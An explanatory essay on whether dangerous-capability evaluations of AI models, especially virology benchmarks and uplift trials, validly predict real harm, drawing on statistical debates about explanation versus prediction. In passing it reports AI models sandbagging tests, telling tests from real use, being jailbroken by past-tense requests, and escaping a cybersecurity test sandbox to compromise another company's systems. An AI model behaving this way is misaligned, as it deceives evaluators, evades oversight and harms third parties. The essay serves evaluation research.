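# Predictive and construct validity in dangerous-capability evaluations

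## What dangerous-capability evaluations claim and how a test can be valid

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do alone, or help a particular person or group do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model itself. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) distinguishes this from alignment, which is whether the model behaves as its developers intended. A model with nothing wrong in its alignment can still be dangerous if it obediently helps a malicious user. It is also possible for a model to break rules without being able to hurt anyone.

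Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Others give the model software tools and a multi-step task, and a few compare people who have access to the model with people who do not.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked at eight AI companies and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight had published no biological evaluations. Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, a group that works on pandemic prevention. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5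 for a week in April 2026, with one layer of biological content filtering switched off. Ho and Berg see a reason to trust outside testers more, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability creates extra safety work for itself.

Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because, as Ho and Berg recount, the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons. Developers can also use the results to clear a model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a developer that publishes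 its models' weights, rated its Beam model "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that it posed no material added danger compared with similar open models. Beam received this rating even though it beat the human expert reference on all four biology knowledge benchmarks. On one of the four, all thirteen models in the comparison beat the experts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Of the three public biology benchmarks that developers most often reported in 2025, Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was by far the most informative about real danger. SecureBio wrote it with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited every question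 without knowing who had written it, and the team removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. The methods are dual-use, meaning that a technique used in vaccine research could also be used to make a weapon. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to print.

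The scoring is strict. Below each question stand four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick every correct one and no incorrect one. Write Sᵢ for the correct set on question i and Ŝᵢ for the chosen set. With N questions, and with **1**[·] equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not, the score is

accuracy = (1/N) Σ **1**[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

There is no partial credit, so a random guess at the set is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

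SecureBio gave virologists only questions from their declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, higher than 94% of the virologists. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. By April 2026, the early GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. On those 107, GLM-5.2, the best open model in Reflection's comparison, scored 56.4%, and human experts scored 21.1%.

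Those gaps look enormous partly because of the scoring rule, under which a fairly modest advantage on each statement can double the score. Suppose every question had seven statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. An average score of 22.1% would then correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 89%. Real statements are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

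### From a score to a harm

A score of 52% is a fact about answers to questions. Getting from there to a claim about danger takes three further inferences.

The first inference is from a model's score to its capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. An evaluator can expect it to score about 60% on further questions from the same set. To predict how it would perform in real attacks, the evaluator has to assume that the test tasks represent those attacks well. The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tooling later built by other researchers, the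 same model exploited 71% on the first attempt.

The next step is from capability to uplift, which is the increase in a person's success at a task caused by access to an AI model. A model may be excellent at troubleshooting and still provide no uplift, because its user already has good colleagues or is stuck on a problem that advice can't fix. Measuring uplift therefore requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. The result also depends on the task. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, and contrasts it with a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect on finishing the practical work. SecureBio's own staff treat this step as unfinished. In *2025 in Review*,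 Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe moving their tools from testing "does the model know biology" towards testing whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

The last inference goes from uplift to the probability and size of harm. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make it in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They treat the virology score as "a reasonable proxy" for useful ability, and say biological risk depends on how many people have access to the skills, whether any of them intends an attack, and how severe the attack would be. So far, a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skills. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that extending them to hundreds of millions of chatbot users would raise the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude.

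This multiplication needs another term, the chance that someone with both the skill and the intent succeeds. Hendrycks and Hiscott know that skill is not the only barrier, since they also want laboratories that run experiments for remote customers to screen for dangerous sequences. But if a lack of materials, equipment and hands-on practice holds most people back, a millionfold rise in access to advice raises the risk by far less than a millionfold. Ho and Berg cite virologists who point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, then reply that quite a lot of people already have access to one. In Musheno's ladder analogy, every actor starts with some rungs in place (money, training, equipment) and a model adds others, so the same model may take a well-equipped laboratory to the top and leave a novice near the bottom.

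Tests of cyberattack capability are closer to the real harm, because the whole operation happens on computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, so the test itself caused real damage.

The chain also explains a disagreement about which results deserve trust. Barnett and Thiergart hold that success on a test proves a minimum level of ability, while failure proves little, since better elicitation might have turned it into success. Ho and Berg say nearly the reverse about biology benchmarks, where they consider a poor score a good sign and a high one "highly ambiguous". Both can be right because they are discussing different links in the chain. A high score is good evidence of some capability but weak evidence of harm. A real lack of capability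 would be reassuring, but a low score may not establish it. This matters most when evaluators use a low score to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is called a rule-out.

### Criterion, construct and content

Evaluators rarely get to observe the harm they want to prevent, so they use a benchmark score as a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to observe. Whether the surrogate is any good is a question of its validity, a term with several meanings.

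A criterion is the outcome outside the test that a score is meant to forecast. For the virology test it might be whether a novice who has the model completes a laboratory procedure or, at the far end, whether an attack happens. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a criterion observed later or independently. The simplest measure of it is the correlation between score and criterion. Take n models, let xᵢ be the test score of model i, and let yᵢ be the share of novices who succeed in the laboratory with its help. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

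r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when a straight line through the scores doesn't help predict the outcome. Calculating r requires several models with both a test score and an outcome, so a laboratory trial of a single model yields no correlation. r also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If laboratory success rose by exactly one percentage point for every ten points of test score, r would be 1, even though a model that gained 40 points on the test would help only four more novices in a hundred.

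A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, so evaluators infer it from performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that attribute. The answer key for SecureBio's test records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that single experts are worse than expected at finding the consensus of their field, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. The score may therefore measure agreement with expert opinion, which is nearly the same as troubleshooting skill where the experts are right. But models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, and nobody can tell from the score whether the models or the experts were wrong on those.

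Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the activity or knowledge it claims to cover. The virology test does well here because working virologists wrote the questions from problems they had met in the lab. Running only part of a test can reduce its content validity. Reflection ran only the text questions, dropping 172 of 279, although the test's makers stress that practical troubleshooting is often visual. Reflection does warn in its report that the result should not be read as a score on the whole benchmark.

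A test can have one kind of validity without the others. If the virology test measured troubleshooting skill perfectly, but novices with a high-scoring model still failed because they contaminated their samples before any advice could help, the test would have excellent construct validity and almost no predictive validity for laboratory success. The reverse could happen if the wording of the statements often gave the answer away, and the models best at spotting such clues were also the best at coaching beginners, because both abilities come with general competence. The scores would then predict laboratory success well but measure something other than what the test is named for. In both cases the questions could cover practical virology thoroughly, so content validity doesn't show whether a test has construct or predictive validity.

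### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute this gap to three weaknesses.

Many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the capability they are supposed to measure. Models can reach the right answers to multiple-choice questions through shortcuts. Some models' training data included the test questions, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. In experiments, models have also scored below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

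Benchmark scores can also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study they cite, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

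The remaining weakness is coverage, because no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Little of this evidence is about weapons. The study of warm models concerns how a model tends to behave, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure the most a model can do, and a gap in one does not show a gap of the same size in the other. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, but sandbagging and weak elicitation make scores too low, so lowering a score slightly is not a reliable correction.

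People who accept all of this still disagree about when an evaluation is good enough to act on. Some think it is enough for the scores to predict what happens outside the test, whatever they measure. Others think evaluators must also show that the test measures the capability it names, because otherwise there is no reason to expect scores that predicted well for past models to do so for the next one. A third view is that the evidence needed depends on the decision, so the same score can be enough for one choice and too little for another.

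## How explanatory and predictive modelling differ

The dispute over whether a test should forecast outcomes or measure what it is named for resembles an older one in statistics about what a statistical model is for. A statistical model, which need not involve AI, is an equation or procedure that links inputs to an outcome, such as years of training to success in a laboratory.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes two uses of statistical models. Explanatory modelling tests causal explanations, and its practitioners aim to identify a cause and estimate the size of its effect without systematic error. Predictive modelling aims to predict new or future observations. It succeeds if the predictions are accurate for cases not used to build the model, even if nobody understands why the model works.

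Researchers in many fields assume that a good explanation will also predict well, and Shmueli thinks they seldom check. Two leading information-systems journals published 1,072 papers between 1990 and 2006. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that claimed to predict something, and only seven of those did any proper predictive modelling or testing.

### Theory, causes and time

Shmueli traces the difference to the gap between constructs and measurements. An explanatory researcher starts from a theory in which one construct causes another through a function F. She picks measurements to stand for the constructs and an equation f to stand for F. For a biology evaluation, the constructs might be an AI model's skill at troubleshooting experiments and the ability of novices to do virology with its help. The measurements might be a test score and the share of novices who complete one set procedure.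 Her conclusions are only as good as the match between f and F. A predictive researcher cares about the measurements themselves and will replace f with any equation that forecasts them better.

Four contrasts follow from this: theory against data, causation against association, retrospective against prospective work, and bias against variance.

The Netflix Prize illustrates the contrast between theory and data. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could improve its predictions of film ratings by at least 10%. An explanation of people's taste in films would almost certainly have to include actors and directors, but a team from AT&T's research laboratory, which later shared in the win, found that adding such facts about the films did nothing to improve its best methods. Knowing which films a person had chosen to rate did help, regardless of the ratings they gave.

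Theory also determines what a researcher has to check. Shmueli includes construct validation, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, in explanatory modelling. The main check in predictive modelling is whether the equation does much worse on held-out data than on the data used to fit it. An evaluator building a predictive model therefore needs outcomes for AI models she left out when fitting it.

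Shmueli illustrates the difference between causation and association with online auctions. Economists studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to learn what determines the final price. They left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because it results from the bidders' choices and would have distorted the other estimates. But forecasters who predict the price during an auction use the number of bids so far.

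The distinction matters when someone intends to change something. Suppose AI models with high virology scores also write unusually clear instructions, and the clear writing is what helps novices. The score would then predict novices' success well, but training a model to fail the virology questions would lower its score without making it less helpful to novices.

A forecaster is also limited to information available when the forecast is made. The barrel in which a wine matured may help explain its quality, but a forecaster can't use that information while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release an AI model has test scores but no record of how the public used it after release.

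Explanation and prediction favour different kinds of data. Experiments are by far the best source for causal explanation. For prediction, Shmueli notes, observational data are sometimes better than "overly clean" experimental data, because they include the noise and uncontrolled conditions in which the forecast will be used. An uplift trial that fixes everyone's equipment and working hours is good at isolating the AI model's contribution, but those controls can make it a worse guide to what people would achieve in their own laboratories.

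### Why a false equation can predict better

The contrast between bias and variance is the most surprising of the four, because it means a false equation can predict better than the true one.

Let f(x) be the true average outcome for cases with inputs x, and let f̂(x) be a researcher's estimate of it from a sample. A different sample would have given a different estimate. If Y is the outcome of a new case with inputs x, the expected squared error of the prediction is

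E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²]

Var(Y) is irreducible noise, the scatter of individual outcomes around their true average, which would remain even if the researcher knew f exactly. The second term is squared bias, where bias is how far off the estimate would be on average over many samples, usually because the equation has the wrong form. The last term is estimation variance, which is how much the estimate varies from one sample to another.

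The formula comes from writing the error as (Y − f) + (f − E[f̂]) + (E[f̂] − f̂) and squaring it. The cross-products average to zero because the new case's noise has mean zero and is independent of the sample, and because E[f̂] − f̂ also has mean zero.

An explanatory researcher tries to remove bias because a biased estimate misstates the effect she is studying. A forecaster tries to minimize total prediction error, and will accept some bias if this reduces the error from variance by more than the bias adds.

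A small example shows how this works. Suppose the truth is

Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where the noise ε has variance 4 and β₂ is 0.3. The researcher has 20 observations. The two predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1.

If she keeps x₂ in the equation, she has to estimate its coefficient. That estimate has variance 4/20 = 0.2, and since x₂² averages 1, it adds 0.2 to the expected squared error for a typical new case. If she drops x₂, she avoids this error, but every prediction misses 0.3x₂, whose square averages 0.09. Estimating β₁ adds 0.2 either way. The false equation therefore predicts better, with a total expected squared error of 4 + 0.2 + 0.09 = 4.29, compared with 4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 4.4 for the true one.

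Twenty noisy observations are too few to estimate such a small effect accurately. The standard error of the estimate is √0.2, or about 0.45, which is larger than the coefficient itself. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will have the wrong sign in roughly one sample in four. Treating the coefficient as zero is certainly wrong, but on average it produces a smaller error than estimating it.

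In this example the advantage is slight, about 2.5% of the total error, and it disappears with more data. Estimating the coefficient from n observations adds 4/n to the error, which falls below the 0.09 added by dropping x₂ once n reaches 45. The advantage is larger when there are many weak predictors. With ten uncorrelated predictors like x₂ and still only 20 observations, estimating all ten coefficients adds 2 to the error, while dropping all ten adds 0.9.

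Shmueli gives the general condition, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q predictors lowers the expected error when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the noise variance, X₂ holds the sample values of the omitted predictors, β₂ holds their true coefficients, and H₁ is the matrix that projects onto the retained predictors. The right-hand side measures the part of the omitted predictors' contribution that the retained predictors cannot reproduce. In the example it is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, well below 4. So omitting predictors improves prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the predictors are strongly correlated with one another.

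The false equation is especially misleading about causes when x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated. Suppose their correlation were 0.9, β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 0.3. An equation containing only x₁ would give it a coefficient of about 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27, because the coefficient would include part of x₂'s effect. That coefficient is fine for forecasting, but it overstates the effect of changing x₁ alone by 27%.

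Shmueli ends with a warning from Hagerty and Srinivasan that higher predictive validity does not make a model "truer". Dangerous-capability evaluations are prone to this problem because outcomes are scarce. With laboratory results for only a handful of AI models, a crude forecast from a single score could easily be more accurate than a well-founded equation with a separate term for each skill. Its greater accuracy would be very little evidence of which skills matter.

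### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought his profession had its priorities backwards. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, put 98% of statisticians in a "data modeling culture". They assume that a particular kind of equation, plus random noise, generated the data. Then they estimate its parameters and check the result with goodness-of-fit tests. The other 2% treat the process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. (Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician who wrote one of the printed comments, said the second group was a lot bigger than that around Stanford.)

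Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, applied his standard to his own work. In the 1970s he worked on a government project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. The team had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The equations produced too many false alarms in the test, and he judged the project a failure.

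Breiman objected that the majority draw conclusions about their equation's mechanism, which may be nothing like nature's. Standard checks often fail to expose the difference. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, the usual tests did not reject a straight-line relationship until the curvature was extreme. Several equations can also fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from thirty, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the best. Each leads to a different conclusion about which predictors matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell incompatible stories about the same crime.

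His best-known example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, the standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong on 17.4% of held-out patients. A random forest, which combines the votes of many partly randomised decision trees, was wrong on 12.3%.

The two methods also ranked the variables differently. In the regression, variables 7 and 11 looked most important, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that nobody dies. The forest ranked variables 12 and 17 highest, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that better prediction is associated with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

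Half of that conclusion is very convincing, since nobody should believe an equation's account of the causes if it barely beats a constant guess. The other half is weaker, because accuracy can't show which of variables 12 and 17, if either, affects survival. The two are so highly correlated that Breiman himself calls them surrogates for each other. The forest also classified only about eight more of the 155 patients correctly than the regression did. And Breiman picked out the two variables after running a forest on the same patients, so their 14.3% error rate is probably a little too low.

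David Cox, a statistician at Oxford, made the most serious objection in his comment on Breiman's article. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy. But people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data. His examples were the future course of the human form of mad cow disease in Britain, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process.

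Breiman agreed that when there is too little data to base a prediction on and a policy decision has to be made anyway, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He still thought Cox was far too attached to data models in other situations. Efron thought prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only to predict the right address from handwriting, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to find causes. Forecasting the harm from a new kind of AI model seems much closer to Cox's epidemic example than to reading handwritten addresses.

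### The case for prediction in psychology

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that psychologists had mostly chosen explanation without thinking about it, and that much of the field consists of intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict what people will do.

Part of the trouble is how psychologists measure success. They often use R², the share of the variation in an outcome that an equation accounts for, and usually calculate it on the same people they used to fit the equation. Because fitting selects the coefficients that best match those people, it also captures chance patterns in their data, which is called overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall give an example with 50 people and 20 predictors, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. The average R² in the sample is 0.45, but the true value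 is 0.07, and the fitted equation's R² in new people is only 0.02. With 200 people and five strong predictors, the problem nearly disappears, and the three figures are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30.

Researchers can also overfit when they choose an analysis. If they try several and report the one with the most favourable result, they are fitting their method to chance features of one sample. Yarkoni and Westfall regard this practice, known as p-hacking, as a special case of overfitting.

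They recommend cross-validation as the remedy. A researcher splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the equation on nine of them and predicts the tenth. She repeats this until every part has served once as the test, then averages the errors. All choices that depend on the data should be made inside this loop. Even putting the whole dataset on a common scale before splitting it lets information leak from the test cases into the fitting. An evaluator who tried a dozen benchmarks and kept the one that best matched the known laboratory results would be making a similar mistake.

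Careful testing tends to produce modest results. One study used brain scans, genes and behaviour to predict which of 692 adolescents would be binge drinkers two years later, at 16. Its accuracy was at most 70%, compared with 55% by chance. But smoking at 14 had a correlation of 0.75 with binge drinking at 16, so a clinician could have done almost as well by asking about cigarettes. A forecast should therefore be compared with the simplest alternative as well as with chance.

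Yarkoni and Westfall still want psychologists to study causes. They say randomised experiments should remain the gold standard for causal conclusions, and that prediction is not an end in itself outside applied work. They expect that a period of taking prediction seriously will lead to better explanations.

One of their examples gives this bet some support. Twenty people studied a set of faces and later, in a brain scanner, judged whether they had seen each face before. A statistical model trained on the scans predicted those judgements with up to 90% accuracy, but could not consistently beat chance at telling which faces people had really seen. Accuracy on held-out cases helped to establish that the scans track the belief that a face is familiar, and what a measure tracks is very nearly a question of construct validity. The sample was small, though, and Yarkoni and Westfall allow that a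 larger one might have revealed some trace of which faces people had really seen.

The opposite mistake is to build a model for prediction and then read it as an explanation, without considering what the researchers gave up for better predictions. Del Giudice's *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (2024) describes this as ubiquitous in scientific uses of machine learning. Models built to predict are often deliberately biased, or too complex to interpret. Someone who made this mistake with the equation that wrongly omits x₂ would conclude from its better forecasts that x₂ has no effect.

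### Combining the two aims

Shmueli prefers to treat explanation and prediction as two dimensions, so that any model has some amount of each. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly had the planets circling the Earth, but its predictions were good enough for navigators to use for centuries. Darwin's theory of evolution is a great scientific advance, though its predictive accuracy is hard to test. She recommends that researchers choose their main aim in advance, because it affects every later step, and then report how the model does on both dimensions.

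Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, likewise describe predictive accuracy and interpretability as complements. They also call for common standards for evaluating predictions and a better account of how predictable complex social systems are. Without that account, a poor forecast is hard to interpret, because the model may be bad or the outcome may have been unpredictable.

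Hofman, Watts and colleagues, including Yarkoni, turned this into a research programme in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021). They write for a field where social scientists, who are used to explaining things, now work alongside computer scientists, who are used to predicting them. They call for "integrative modelling", in which the same research aims both to explain and to predict.

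Uplift suits this approach because studying it involves both measuring a causal effect and predicting the next AI model's uplift from its test score. An integrated study would run randomised trials with several AI models and use the results to build a method for forecasting uplift from test scores. The researchers would then publish a forecast for an AI model that had not yet been through a trial, and run that trial to check the forecast.

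Without the forecast, the researchers would have sound facts about past AI models but no evidence that the scores predict anything about the next one. They would also need the randomisation, because otherwise they might attribute to the AI model results that were due to the skill of the people who chose to use it. Doing both would be expensive, because every data point requires a whole laboratory trial. With only five or six data points, estimation variance would be large, and the researchers would probably have to use a very simple equation, even if they knew it was false.

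## The case for judging an evaluation by its predictions

Someone who thinks accurate forecasts are enough would be willing to use an equation they knew was false. If the equation accurately predicts what novices achieve in a laboratory from benchmark scores, a developer can act on those predictions now and leave the question of what the benchmark measures for later.

The great advantage of judging an evaluation by its predictions is that anyone can check them. Suppose an evaluator predicts that a new model will raise the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure from 5% to 12%. A critic who rejects her theory of laboratory skill can still run the trial and count how many succeed. If 30% do, everyone can see that she underestimated the risk, and by how much. It is far harder to settle whether a set of questions measures "troubleshooting skill", because much of the evidence is expert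 opinion, and experts may disagree. Developers release new models every few months without waiting for experts to resolve these disagreements.

People who want proof of what a test measures also have to rely on predictions. Anyone who calls a test a measure of troubleshooting skill expects its scores to correlate with whatever that skill affects, such as success with unfamiliar procedures. If those predictions fail, the claim about measurement was wrong, and if they come true, it is hard to see what else someone deciding on a release needs to know.

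*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes testing how well developers can predict their models' behaviour. In a "prediction evaluation", a regulator writes new tests of the same general kind as those a developer has already run. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer, prevents it from running them, and asks whether the model will pass each one. A developer whose yes-or-no answers are little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator might demand more testing or block the release. Chan admits that running more tests may be easier than asking for forecasts about them, and that perhaps nobody can make such forecasts well. A regulator who punishes underestimates most heavily, because they are more harmful, also gives developers a reason to overestimate everything.

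### Questionnaire items that only had to work

Psychologists have already tried choosing test questions purely by results. Early personality questionnaires instead used statements that their writers thought reflected a trait. The scores were often only weakly related to anything outside the test, and people could easily slant their answers.

Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley used a different method for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which they introduced in 1940. To build its eight basic clinical scales, Hathaway compared the answers of patients who had a particular diagnosis with those of people who had no diagnosis, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. A statement could count towards the depression score even if nobody could explain how it related to depression.

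The psychologist Paul Meehl supplied the theory in 1945, according to a history of the test from the University of Minnesota (2022). He argued that answering a question is itself a behaviour. If a patient agrees that he sleeps badly, the tester needs to know what else is true of people who agree with that statement, which she can learn from data without checking how he sleeps. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2021), a tribute to Meehl, traces to this first article his lifelong belief that well-collected data should settle psychological questions. The MMPI became the world's most widely used measure of psychopathology.

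This way of building a test is prone to overfitting. If a researcher tries 500 statements unrelated to illness, and keeps every one whose difference between the groups would arise by chance only 5% of the time, about 25 will pass. Hathaway had hospital wards full of patients, but an evaluator who chose benchmark questions the same way, keeping those that separate AI models that helped novices from models that didn't, would have far fewer cases.

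Later researchers tried to describe the personality behind each pattern of MMPI scores, so that clinicians could predict outcomes that nobody had yet compared with those scores.

### Formulas against experts

Meehl then applied the same standard to psychologists' own judgement. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in her head, while in the statistical method, a fixed formula combines it.

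*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an early comparison of the two kinds of procedure. In 1928 a sociologist named Burgess took 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as the number of previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole. They were much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

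A 1941 study used a scale made of 30 ratings to forecast how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Overall, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff's figure was probably inflated, because their forecasts seem to have influenced the later ratings of how the patients had done.

Meehl found about 20 such studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them. By 1996 Grove had collected 136. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Clearly better meant a lead about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The experts always had at least the information the formula used, and in most studies they had more. Their training and experience made almost no difference.

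A safety team that reads through test results and forms an overall impression is using the clinical method, so this record should worry it. Burgess didn't need any parole outcomes to construct his count. Experts had said in advance which factors were favourable, and he gave each one equal weight. An AI developer could construct a similar count of warning signs now. But Burgess only knew that his count worked because he could look up what had happened to 3,000 people.

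### Correlates of uplift

For biological risk, the closest equivalent to those parole records is the uplift trial, and very few exist. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is partly a plan for learning more from those few. The post ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, evaluations run on a computer, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have carried it out without AI.

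SecureBio defends evaluations mainly on the grounds that they cost less than uplift trials. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. An uplift trial with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, and SecureBio thinks only one so far has been large enough, run by an organisation called Active Site. By the time a trial's results come out, developers may have replaced the model it tested.

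The proposal is to use each expensive trial to find out which cheap benchmarks deserve attention. Researchers would record how participants used the AI model and where they went wrong. Suppose model B helped people avoid a common mistake in a laboratory method and model A did not. The researchers would then look for a benchmark task about that method on which B also beats A. They would also check whether the difference in overall uplift between two models matches the difference in their benchmark scores. SecureBio calls results that pass such checks "correlates of uplift", after "correlates of protection", the easily measured immune markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

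Suppose three models scored 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark and raised novices' success rates by 2, 5 and 8 percentage points in trials. This uplift rises by 0.3 points for each point of score, so an evaluator would forecast an uplift of 11 points for a new model that scores 70. She could make that forecast before release by running only the benchmark.

Almost any smooth curve would fit three points, and the forecast lies outside the range of the data. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once a model passes some threshold, as happened with coding agents, and that it may be impossible to know in advance where those thresholds are in biology. If there is such a jump, a straight-line forecast would be most wrong at the point where the danger begins. SecureBio also concedes that the link between evaluation scores and potential for harm is poorly understood, and that wrongly clearing a model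 is much worse than a false alarm.

One reader of the post doubted that researchers would get a clear answer from the logs, because they would have to assume both that a newer model would have given better advice at the point where a participant failed and that the better advice would have changed the result. He still saw some value in case studies showing that newer models no longer make a particular mistake. Looking for correlates of uplift is a sensible research plan, but none has been established yet.

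### Deployment simulation

The most thorough attempt so far to forecast what AI models do after release concerns a different kind of outcome, which is how often they misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI published it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
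2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. OpenAI fixes the instructions for an AI grader, which counts each kind of misbehaviour. The rates become the forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results.

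Simulated conversations have the advantage of giving the model little reason to suspect a test. When researchers asked a copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from an evaluation, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests.

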